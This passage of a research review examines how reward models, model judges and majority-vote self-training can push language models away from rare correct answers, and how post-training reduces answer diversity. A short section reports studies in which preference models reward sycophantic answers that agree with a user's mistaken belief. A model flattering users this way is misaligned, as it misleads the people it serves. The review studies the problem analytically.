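For a factual question, the share of raters who prefer an answer also may not match how often it is true. Raters might, for example, compare two answers about where appendix pain occurs in a patient whose organs are mirrored. If 80% of them know only the usual rule, the wrong answer, "lower right", gets a reward log 4 higher than the correct one. If 80% instead know about the exception, the correct answer gets the same advantage, and training amplifies it equally. Majority preference works against a rare valid case only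 when most raters are wrong about it, and neither paper measures how often that happens.

### Whether raters reject unfamiliar truths

The HelpSteer result establishes a preference between answers that raters considered equally correct. It does not establish that raters mark rare facts as false, because Zhang and colleagues took the correctness ratings as given. If a rater had marked a true but obscure statement as wrong, the mistake would be in those ratings.

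The closest experiment concerns popular misconceptions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), people and the preference model for Claude 2 (an Anthropic system) compared truthful corrections of a user's mistaken belief with answers that convincingly agreed with it. Both the people and the preference model sometimes chose the false answer. But the false answers also agreed with the user and came from a model told to be persuasive, so the unfamiliarity of the truthful answers may have had little to do with the result.

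Later work makes the general claim look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and another preference dataset, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers agreed with users somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

### How reward models score unusual answers

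Few experiments directly test how reward models score rare facts. A good test would compare the rewards for true statements that match in length, style and difficulty but differ in how often the facts appear in ordinary text. None of the experiments below does quite this.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on whether reward models favour familiar text, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 per model) as the answer. Eight of the ten models gave significantly higher rewards to words that are more frequent in English. All ten did so when the question asked for the "best" thing, and seven did when it asked for the "worst" thing.

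Pleasant words are also more common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for sentiment. The effect then remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They stress that it did not disappear entirely, though for "best" it mostly did. They suggest that the reward models inherited a bias towards common words from their base models. These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a common wrong answer would score higher than a rare correct one.

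Wording can also lead a reward model to rank a correct answer below a wrong one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when "I'm not entirely sure, but" was added to the start of the correct answer. This matters for exceptions if people tend to state them more cautiously than rules, though the experiment did not look at exceptions separately.

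*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a set of questions with several valid answers, called "Ties". A reward model does well on these if every valid answer outscores every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored valid answers. The second condition makes the push towards correctness stronger than the push towards one favourite, which is a sensible but weak safeguard. A reward model with a right–wrong gap of 1 and a gap of 0.5 among valid answers passes, yet training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the best-scored valid answer over the worst-scored one by e⁵, or about 150. The score also doesn't depend on which valid answers are rare.

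*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared scores from six reward models and four model judges with human ratings of 750 answers to open-ended requests, using 25 ratings per answer. The model scores followed the average human ratings less closely among answers of similar quality, and also where raters disagreed most. Any imperfect scorer would produce part of the first result, because correlations shrink when the answers hardly differ. The first result fits the worry that reward models assign different scores to answers that people like equally, but it does not show whether unusual answers get lower scores.

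### How model judges score unusual answers

There is more evidence for language models that act as judges, which now supply many preference labels and some rewards. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on, and looked at each answer's *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Most of the judges favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than people did, and for most it made little difference whether they had written that answer themselves. The judges were fairly old models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, with some Llama 3 models added later. The study did not control for correctness, so a judge may sometimes have marked down a surprising answer because it was wrong.

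*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training barely strengthens this preference, even though it makes a model's own writing more predictable.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate against the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false one. Many judges rejected candidates that matched the new reference, even though their instructions required them to accept those candidates. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a judge would score by rejecting everything. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets.

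The judge seems to lose accuracy because the reference conflicts with the answer it would give itself. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a reference that matched the judge's own mistaken answer, the loss almost disappeared. Swapping in famous names caused more errors than swapping in obscure ones, whereas a simple bias against unfamiliar answers would have the opposite effect. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on those science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

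All the replacement answers were false, so they are only an analogue of rare truths, and a judge that rejected them was factually correct. But a judge that knows only the usual position of the appendix would face the same kind of conflict if the reference correctly said "lower left", and the experiment suggests that some judges would overrule the reference. *Task Matters* (2025) also found GPT-4o rejecting answers that matched the supplied text but contradicted its own knowledge. It warns that newer models may be worse, but Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 as a judge suggests the opposite.

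Familiarity can also affect how models answer questions themselves. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept multiple-choice questions fixed and changed how well known the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 65.1% with randomly chosen wrong options and 58.7% when every wrong option was better known than the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. Several small open models hardly changed, and one improved, perhaps because some famous names were obviously wrong. Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of −0.89 between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option, but a strong negative correlation is close to inevitable when every wrong option is selected to be more popular than the right one.

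A drop of six or seven points is small on a test, but the errors behind it do more damage when a judge makes them during training. The judge can give the rare correct answer a 0 and the common wrong one a 1, and a small β greatly magnifies that gap.

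## Training on agreement with the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based a training method, test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*), on consensus rewards, which treat a model's most common answer as correct. The model trains on the same questions it is later tested on, but without their correct answers.

One round of training on a question has five steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
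2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label. (This "majority" is only the largest group and may be well under half.)
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. GRPO updates the model with these rewards.
5. On the next pass the updated model answers the question again, and its new responses decide a new label.

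Zuo and colleagues trained models for ten passes over MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 80 passes over AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder ones. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME. Trained models also beat the majority vote of the model they started from, which is possible because the labels improve along with the model.

Part of the gain probably comes from better formatting. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same method. The share of its responses to MATH-500 problems that had no readable final answer fell from 33% before training to 1.8% after.

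### Why the majority is often right

Voting works well when wrong answers scatter. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 20 wrong answers. In 64 responses, the correct answer gets about 19 votes and each wrong one about two, so the label is almost always right even though most responses are wrong.

Now suppose that one wrong answer has a probability of 40%. The correct answer still has 30%, but it wins the vote only about 15% of the time. More votes make this worse, and with 1,000 responses the correct answer would win less than one time in 10,000. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish chance variation in a finite sample, which more votes reduce, from bias in the model's most probable answer, which they say is generally impossible to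 identify without outside supervision. Their method therefore addresses only chance variation, by making smaller updates on questions where another sample could easily have produced a different winner.

Wrong answers are more likely to coincide when a question has few possible answers. Zuo and colleagues also tested six models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. For all six, accuracy changed less favourably on GPQA than on the other three benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. This may be partly because some of these models specialise in mathematics. But many factual questions have even fewer possible answers. When a question asks on which side a patient with mirrored organs will feel appendix pain, nearly every wrong answer is "lower right".

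*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no way of combining answers is more accurate than majority voting when all voters are equally accurate and their answers are independent given the correct answer. The paper applies this result to repeated samples from one model. Those samples are equally accurate by construction, but they are not independent given the correct answer. If one response makes a common mistake, another response to the same question is more likely to make it too.

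### What happens when the label is wrong

Even a wrong label can produce many correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer gets four of 32 votes, the most popular wrong answer gets six, and the other 22 responses give scattered wrong answers. Those 22 correctly receive 0, so 69% of the rewards are accurate. The other ten are wrong, with six 1s for the popular wrong answer and four 0s for the correct one. Shen and colleagues call this the "lucky hit" effect, a term taken from the work on TTRL. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) use it to explain why models can become more accurate than the majority vote they train on.

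However, the percentage makes the rewards look better than they are. On this question, training still rewards only a wrong answer, and the correct answer gets 0, the same as the other wrong answers. Scattered wrong answers help mainly because they let the correct answer win the majority vote more often.

Shen and colleagues give an example with a stronger wrong majority: 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four give other wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each of the 18 gets an advantage of +0.88 and each correct response gets −1.13. Sinha and colleagues' equation, described earlier, gives the effect on the odds. If the wrong answer has probability p and the correct one q, the log odds in favour of the wrong answer grow at the rate

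p(1 − p + q),

whereas a reward for true correctness would move them in the opposite direction at the rate

q(1 − q + p).

With p = 18/32 and q = 10/32, the two rates are 0.42 and 0.39. The consensus reward therefore strengthens the mistake about as fast as an answer key would correct it. Under either reward, a rare correct answer loses probability to more common correct answers, but only under the consensus reward does it also lose probability to a common wrong answer.

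Shen and colleagues found that correct answers do disappear. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 40 competition problems (AMC23) and sampled 32 responses to each problem before and after training. Before training, at least one response was correct for 90% of the problems, a share known as pass@32. After training on majority votes, pass@32 fell to 77.5%, even though average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 56.1%. After training on the true answers, pass@32 was 92.5%. The majority labels, not reinforcement learning in general, seem to have caused the loss in this case. The test was small, since 12.5 percentage points is five problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 370 MATH-500 problems, pass@32 ended at 67.0% with majority labels and 91.6% with true ones.

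### Problems that models stop solving

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the share of correct responses to each problem while three small models trained. They compared each problem's average share over the first three checkpoints with its average over the last five. A problem counted as *degraded* if the share started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 percentage points, and as *learned* if it started below 15% and reached at least 50%. The other categories were problems the model got right throughout, problems it got wrong throughout, and two middle groups.

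In Lin and colleagues' main analysis, which combines the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, performance degraded on 21.6% of problems, the models learned to solve 0.7%, and they answered 44.5% correctly throughout. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from TTRL comes from making a model more consistent on problems it could already solve, and that the average does not show the damage.

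The models differed enormously on MATH-500:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Right throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 74.4% |

All three models worked on the same 500 problems, and Llama accounts for 269 of the 342 degraded cases, or nearly four-fifths. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects one weak model. Difficulty also matters. On AIME 2025, Llama had almost no degraded cases because it could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. The worst losses came where a model found the correct answer often but not reliably.

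The categories also exaggerate the contrast between harm and benefit, because the ratio of 31 to 1 uses a broad definition of harm and a narrow definition of learning. A fall from 90% to 65% can count as degraded, but a problem that rises from 40% to 100% goes into a middle group called "marginal stable" instead of counting as learned, because it did not start below 15%.

Llama's numbers also conflict with its reported test accuracy. Lin and colleagues report that the share of correct responses to its degraded problems fell by 63 percentage points on average, so the final share can have been at most 37%. Even with the highest possible values for the other categories, overall accuracy would be about 32%, yet they report 52.1% on the test. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives at most 74%, against a reported 81.0%. They may have scored responses differently in training and testing, but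 the degraded shares probably overstate the loss in test accuracy. Shen and colleagues' pass@32 results are easier to interpret and point in the same direction.

### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues call the short period early in training when the correct answer can still win the vote the *correct-answer extinction window*. Among Llama's MATH-500 problems that ended up degraded or wrong throughout, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Some decline is inevitable because these problems were selected for their poor outcomes. It is more informative that problems rarely recovered once they had degraded.

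The *flip rate*, which is how often the winning answer changes from one training step to the next, is a useful warning sign that can be measured without an answer key. It is high while two answers compete and drops when one takes over. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of samples were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% were correct after it had collapsed. The flip rate also drops when the correct answer takes over, so a low rate alone does not indicate a problem.

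TTRL-Guard, Lin and colleagues' remedy, has three parts:

- *Reward scaling* reduces the weight of a question while its label keeps changing. If the label changed in half of the recent steps, the basic weight is 0.75. Further reductions apply when an answer has a large share of the votes but the label has been unstable, or when no other answer has ever seriously challenged the leader.
- *Minority-preserving sampling* gives a small positive reward to any losing answer with enough votes, so that training does not only push it down. This operates only while the flip rate is above 0.3.
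- *Sparse updating* usually skips a question if its answers once competed but one of them now has most of the votes. The program skips such a question 70% of the time, and at most a quarter of the questions in any step.

The table gives accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
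| TTRL | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| With reward scaling only | 27.1% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| With minority-preserving sampling only | 27.6% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| With sparse updating only | 26.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% |
| All three (TTRL-Guard) | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

Each part of TTRL-Guard helps by itself, and the combination helps most. Lin and colleagues emphasise a relative gain of 54% for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, but the rise from 15.6% to 24.1% amounts to only two or three of the 30 problems. TTRL-Guard mainly preserves what the model could already do. For Llama on MATH-500, the share of problems with a moderate or large decline fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, while the share it learned rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

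### When a smaller group can win

Another approach is to weight each response's vote by the model's confidence during its reasoning, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in a different paper also called *Beyond Majority Voting*. In their example with eight responses, a wrong answer has three votes and the correct one has two, but the correct answer wins because its responses have higher confidence. With their method, SCOPE, Qwen3-8B had an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 58.2% with TTRL, although Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on MATH-500.

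Mehrish and Vascon's method, CoRE, also measures how well the responses that give an answer support one another. It connects two responses only if their final answers agree, and the connection is stronger when their reasoning uses similar text. Every response starts with the same weight. CoRE then repeatedly multiplies each response's weight by the strength of its connections, counting connections to heavily weighted responses more, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Eventually all the weight is on responses with the same answer, and that answer becomes the label.

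Take a correct group of n responses with connections of strength c, and a larger wrong group of m responses with connections of strength d. Let ρ be the total weight of the correct group divided by that of the wrong group. A response has no connection to itself, so in a group with total weight s its support is c × s × (n − 1)/n. Multiplying every weight by its support gives

ρ_new = ρ² × [c(n − 1)/n] / [d(m − 1)/m].

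The correct group gains if ρ_new is larger than ρ. Since all responses start with equal weight, ρ starts at n/m. Substituting this and simplifying gives the condition

c/d > (m − 1)/(n − 1).

With eight correct responses and 24 wrong ones, the connections in the correct group have to be 23/7, or about 3.3, times as strong as those in the wrong group for the correct answer to win. If they are four times as strong, ρ rises from 0.33 to 0.41, 0.60, 1.3 and then 6.4. If they are only three times as strong, ρ falls from 0.33 to 0.30, 0.25 and then 0.18, and the majority answer wins.

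Similarity in the responses' reasoning isn't enough on its own to meet this threshold at the settings Mehrish and Vascon used. They measure similarity by comparing counts of short text fragments, and their formula keeps the strength of each connection between 0.55 and 1, so one group's connections can be at most 1.8 times as strong as another's. Eight responses could outweigh a group of 13 wrong responses, but not a group of 24.

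The required ratio falls when the correct responses are more confident than the wrong ones and rises when they are less confident. CoRE measures confidence as the average log probability of the tokens in a response. If the correct responses lead by δ on this measure, the required ratio is multiplied by e^(−δ/0.25). A δ of 0.30 lowers it from 3.3 to about 1, so the correct responses in the group of eight no longer need more similar reasoning than the wrong ones.

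Mehrish and Vascon tested seven models on six sets of questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 21.7 percentage points with CoRE and 20.4 with majority voting, but the difference between the methods varied widely. On GPQA, CoRE's accuracy was 7.5 points higher than voting's for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 4.6 points lower for Qwen3-8B. In the three cases they plotted, CoRE reached voting's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

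They also examined 128 fairly hard MATH problems one by one. CoRE found the correct answer to ten problems that the majority vote got wrong, and lost four that the vote got right. For most of the ten, the largest group consisted of empty or endlessly repeating responses, and weighting by confidence alone would also have corrected the vote. Only one problem, which asked for an angle in a triangle, needed the full method. Of its 64 responses, 14 gave 35° and eight gave the correct answer, 75°. The two groups were almost equally confident, but the reasoning was more similar within the correct group.

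### Whether these methods reach rare answers

Neither minority-preserving sampling nor CoRE was designed for exceptions that a model mentions only once in a hundred responses. Minority-preserving sampling protects a losing answer only if it gets at least a quarter of the votes, or eight out of 32 responses in Lin and colleagues' version. They collect 64 votes per question, so the minimum is an eighth if the eight may come from all 64. CoRE deliberately excludes any answer that appears only once if a connected group supports another answer. The next table shows how often a correct answer would get enough votes to be considered.

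| Probability of the correct answer | At least 8 of 32 (minority-preserving sampling) | At least 2 of 64 (CoRE) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 84% |
| 1% | about 1 in a billion | 13% |
| 0.1% | practically never | 0.2% |

Even an answer with a probability of 10% is nearly always too rare for minority-preserving sampling to protect. The protection also depends on the flip rate, which is how often the winning answer changes. If 90% of responses place appendix pain on the usual side, the winning answer never changes, so the protection never switches on. Reward scaling reduces the weight of questions whose leading answer has never had a challenger, but only by 15%.

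CoRE's entry requirement is much lower, but a pair of correct responses still has to beat the wrong ones. Against 62 wrong responses, the required ratio is 61. An average log probability can't be higher than zero, so the confidence gap δ is limited by how unsure the wrong responses are. If their tokens have a typical probability of 0.8, δ can be at most 0.22, which lowers the required ratio from 61 to 25, still far above the maximum of 1.8. Under these assumptions, two correct responses could beat a wrong group of at most five. In one of Mehrish and Vascon's examples, two correct responses beat a group of five that had no valid answer.

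Some other proposals could make things worse for rare answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive rewards only when agreement is strong, because a weak majority is often wrong, and adds negative labels to narrow the search. According to Shen and colleagues, these labels target unlikely answers. They would remove many errors, but they could also penalize a correct exception that gets two votes out of 64.

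The underlying problem is that a vote count doesn't show why an answer is rare. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding every losing answer, whatever its quality, and proves that the resulting reward cannot carry more information about correctness than the responses themselves. The theorem does not measure how much information voting loses, because it would hold even if voting lost none. Even keeping all the counts would not solve the problem, because a slip and a little-known fact can both get two votes.

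### Checking answers with code

Evidence from outside the vote can separate such cases. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes T³RL, a method in which a second language model turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, that response counts as several votes; five votes worked best. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

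T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three sets of mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with T³RL and 15.8% with TTRL. It scored 18.3% when the check used the second model but didn't run code, so both parts of the check contributed.

The clearest result comes from logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. The starting model scored 52.1%. Majority voting reduced this to 48.6%, while T³RL, with a logic solver in place of Python, raised it to 78.5%. These puzzles have only four possible solutions, so wrong answers are more likely to match one another.

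A minority benefits only if the verifier is accurate enough. Liao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 73.2% for the verifier of their main model. If it is equally accurate on right and wrong responses, a correct response is worth 1 + 4 × 0.732, or 3.9 votes on average, and a wrong one 2.1. The correct answer then wins if the wrong group is less than about 1.9 times as large as the correct group, so eight correct responses would lose to 24 wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, the eight would win by 40 votes to 24, but three correct responses would still lose to 61 wrong ones, by 61 votes to 15.

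Ignoring all unverified responses would solve this if the verifier made no mistakes. In practice the verifier makes mistakes, and Liao and colleagues found this strict version less reliable. When they used a very small model as the verifier, the labels became less stable than those from ordinary voting.

A program cannot calculate most rare facts, such as whether a patient's organs are mirrored or who first described the condition. Liao and colleagues suggest retrieval systems as a future extension. For facts, this would mean checking an answer against documents, which would work for an exception only if the documents mention it.

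### Training a model to overrule the majority

TRUER, the method of Shen and colleagues, gets its outside evidence from a limited set of problems with known answers, which it uses to train a separate model, the rectifier, to score solutions from 0 to 9. The training gives extra weight to popular wrong answers and unpopular correct ones, the two cases in which a vote is misleading. In one setup, an unpopular correct solution counted 32 times as much as a popular correct one, mainly because there were only 153 unpopular correct solutions, compared with 1,621 popular ones.

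They then freeze the rectifier and use it on new problems. It first checks the most common answer and accepts it if the score is 5 or more. Otherwise, it checks the second most common answer. If it rejects both, every response gets 0 and the question contributes no reward signal in that round.

TRUER was more accurate than majority voting in all nine combinations of model, rectifier and problem set. The improvement ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 to 10.8 for Llama-3.1-8B on AMC23. The Llama result is encouraging because the rectifier had not trained on any AMC problems.

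The audit of the MATH-500 run shows that TRUER improves results mostly by not rewarding popular mistakes, and only occasionally by promoting a correct minority answer. Over 92,160 responses, TRUER rewarded 1,081 wrong ones, while majority voting would have rewarded 4,012. But the number of correct responses without a reward rose from 1,088 to 2,284. When the rectifier moved to the second most common answer and accepted it, that answer was correct 48 times and wrong 25 times. Far more often, the rectifier left the question without a label, including 357 times when the majority answer was wrong.

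Promotion can have a lasting effect. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The correct answer is 1, but most responses gave 3. The rectifier chose 1 at three points early in training, and by the end 24 of 32 responses were correct. With ordinary voting, all 32 final responses were 3. On another problem, the rectifier rejected the popular wrong answer all eight times, but its tie rules kept the few correct responses from becoming the label, and the model never learned the answer.

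An answer in third place cannot be chosen, because the rectifier never receives it. This hardly matters for a question with two plausible answers, such as left or right, because "lower left" can take second place with a single vote. The rectifier must also be able to recall or infer the exception when the main model usually does not, which is a harder requirement to meet.

### The surprisingly popular answer

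Prelec and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to identify a correct minority answer without an answer key or a verifier. As Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Under the method's assumptions, it finds the truth even if the experts are outnumbered.

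In an invented example, 100 people say where a patient with mirrored organs will feel appendix pain. Seventy know only the usual rule, so they answer "lower right" and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 30 know the exception and answer "lower left", but they expect 80% of people to answer "lower right" because they know few people have heard of the exception.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Difference |
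| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower right | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5% | 70% | −20.5 points |
| Lower left | 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5% | 30% | +20.5 points |

"Lower left" loses the vote, but the method selects it because it is surprisingly popular. This works here because people who know an exception usually also know the ordinary rule, and can predict that others will apply it by mistake. If 5% of people had ticked "lower left" by accident and everyone expected about 5% to do so, the answer would not be surprisingly popular. But the method would also select "lower left" if the 30 people shared a little-known false belief, so it does not protect against false claims that are consistent with one another.

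*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) compares ways of combining people's answers to 490 questions from seven studies. A model that uses people's predictions of each other's answers made 27% fewer errors than majority voting, and the simpler surprisingly popular rule performed about as well.

Ai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for language models. They estimate from many questions how often one model gives a certain answer when another model gives the same one, and use those frequencies as the predictions instead of asking the models for them. They prove that in this setting the correct answer's expected lead is never larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority voting. They attribute this to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule less to correct.

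A simple case suggests a different reason. If ten models are each right 80% of the time on questions with two options, any two agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). When seven answer "lower right" and three "lower left", the predicted number of votes for "lower right" is 7 × 0.68 + 3 × 0.32, or 5.7. The actual number is seven, so the majority answer is also the surprisingly popular one. This always happens with equally accurate models and two options. The predictions are averages over all questions, so they don't reflect that most models get this particular question wrong.

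Ai and colleagues also developed an inverse version of the rule, and their methods beat majority voting on two standard benchmarks and a maternal health dataset. But their theorem does not rule out the original idea. In a closer test, each model would predict how other models will answer the specific question. The rule could then select a rare correct answer, but only if the models that give that answer also predict that most others won't.

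## How much variety post-training removes, and how much prompting recovers

Reward training can concentrate a model on one answer in several ways, but the calculations do not show how much variety real models lose or at which stage. Experiments provide some figures and suggest that models give many of the missing answers again when a user asks for several at once.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is how often two replies to the same prompt match. If a model gives its answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent replies match with probability Σ pᵢ², the *collision probability*. Dividing 1 by this gives an effective number of answers, which is 5 for a model that chooses evenly among five answers and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer.

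Rare answers barely affect the score. Suppose a question has two valid answers:

| How often the model gives each | Effective number of answers | Chance that 16 replies include the rarer one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 2 | over 99.99% |
| 9 : 1 | 1.22 | 81% |
| 99 : 1 | 1.02 | 15% |
| 9,999 : 1 | 1.0002 | 0.16% |

If a model stops giving an answer it used to give once in 10,000 replies, its effective number of answers falls from 1.0002 to 1, a change too small for any practical experiment to detect. Measurements of variety are therefore useful for studying moderately uncommon answers but almost useless for very rare ones.

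Long replies seldom match word for word, so researchers usually compare their meanings. A small neural network converts each reply into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and replies with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, averaged over all pairs of replies. The *Vendi score* uses the same similarities to calculate the effective number of distinct replies. For K replies, it is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities after every entry is divided by K. The score is 2 for 16 replies made up of two unrelated groups of eight identical replies, and 1.26 if 15 replies are identical and one is unrelated.

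Semantic distance agrees fairly well with human judgement. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports that it separated varied sets of human-written replies from repetitive ones with about 90% accuracy on one benchmark. But it can miss a small difference that matters. For example, "The pain will be on the lower left" and "the pain will be on the lower right" differ by one word, and their embeddings are probably close together.

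Counting distinct words and phrases can be even more misleading. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by Olmo 3 Think with stories by its base model. The Think model's stories had more varied wording, with a distinct-phrase score of 0.80 compared with 0.23 for the base model, but they were more alike in meaning, with a semantic distance of 0.20 compared with 0.54.

Nonsense is a problem for all these measures because random text is very varied. Khoriaty and colleagues measure how much the last reply still surprises a base model that has read the earlier ones. Random text would score highest, since earlier nonsense does not help predict later nonsense. They therefore multiply the result by a coherence score, 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise of each reply on its own, in bits per byte. This only partly works. With one scoring model, pure noise scored 0.05, below the 0.19 for a coherent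 mixture of replies, but a scrambled mixture scored 0.29. The correction also lowers the score of any text to which the scoring model gives a low probability, which would include an unusual true answer.

Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k replies is correct, does not count errors as variety. But it does not reflect the loss of one correct answer if another remains, and guessing can inflate it. On a question with two options, 16 random guesses would almost always include the correct answer.

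### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 Olmo 3 models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested opinions. Each model gave 16 replies per prompt, and most tasks had about 500 prompts. The models were the base model and three lines descended from it, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Instruct models answer directly, while Think models first write out their reasoning, which the researchers removed before comparing replies. The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with no imitation or preference training.

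The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (none) | (none) | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers for the base model to about 1.8 for both finished models. These losses are slightly understated, because the experiment sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and the base model is more varied at its recommended setting.

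The figure of −38 for Instruct reflects a partial recovery. Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of the base's variety, and this second round of imitation restored some of it. The examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, whereas Think had learned from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrow data caused the steep loss in Think. This is plausible, but Instruct's examples also differed in having no reasoning and including calls to software tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

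Reward optimisation alone cannot easily explain these results, because nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during imitation, which involves no reward. Imitation uses log loss, so it can remove variety only if the training examples lack it. Rewards may still be indirectly responsible. DeepSeek R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, and the experiment did not measure how varied the teachers' answers were. If reinforcement learning had narrowed those answers, Think would have learned the narrower range, much as text-davinci-002 may have picked up patterns from earlier models.

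DPO probably removed little variety from Think because little was left. In Instruct, its effect varied by task, and the averages hide much of this variation. DPO removed 53% of the base model's variety on news summaries and 63% on a test of predicting what code does. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37 points.

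The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of the RL-Zero models had learned very little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. These runs had no KL penalty to protect variety, but models that barely change would be expected to keep their variety without one.

A longer run that rewarded working code is a better test. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of correct programs rose from under 20% to about 66%. Semantic distance across all programs was 0.44, close to the base model's 0.41, but among correct programs it fell from 0.12 to 0.07. By a measure of program structure, the correct programs were almost as varied as before. This evidence is mixed and comes from a single model, but it shows that a large gain in accuracy need not reduce overall variety.

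In two other model families, most of the loss also happened during imitation. Khoriaty and colleagues found this in OLMo 2 using their surprise measure, and Zhang and colleagues found it in Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, by measuring the semantic distance between its poems.

| Model | Base | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
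| OLMo 2 7B, general requests | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | similar to DPO |

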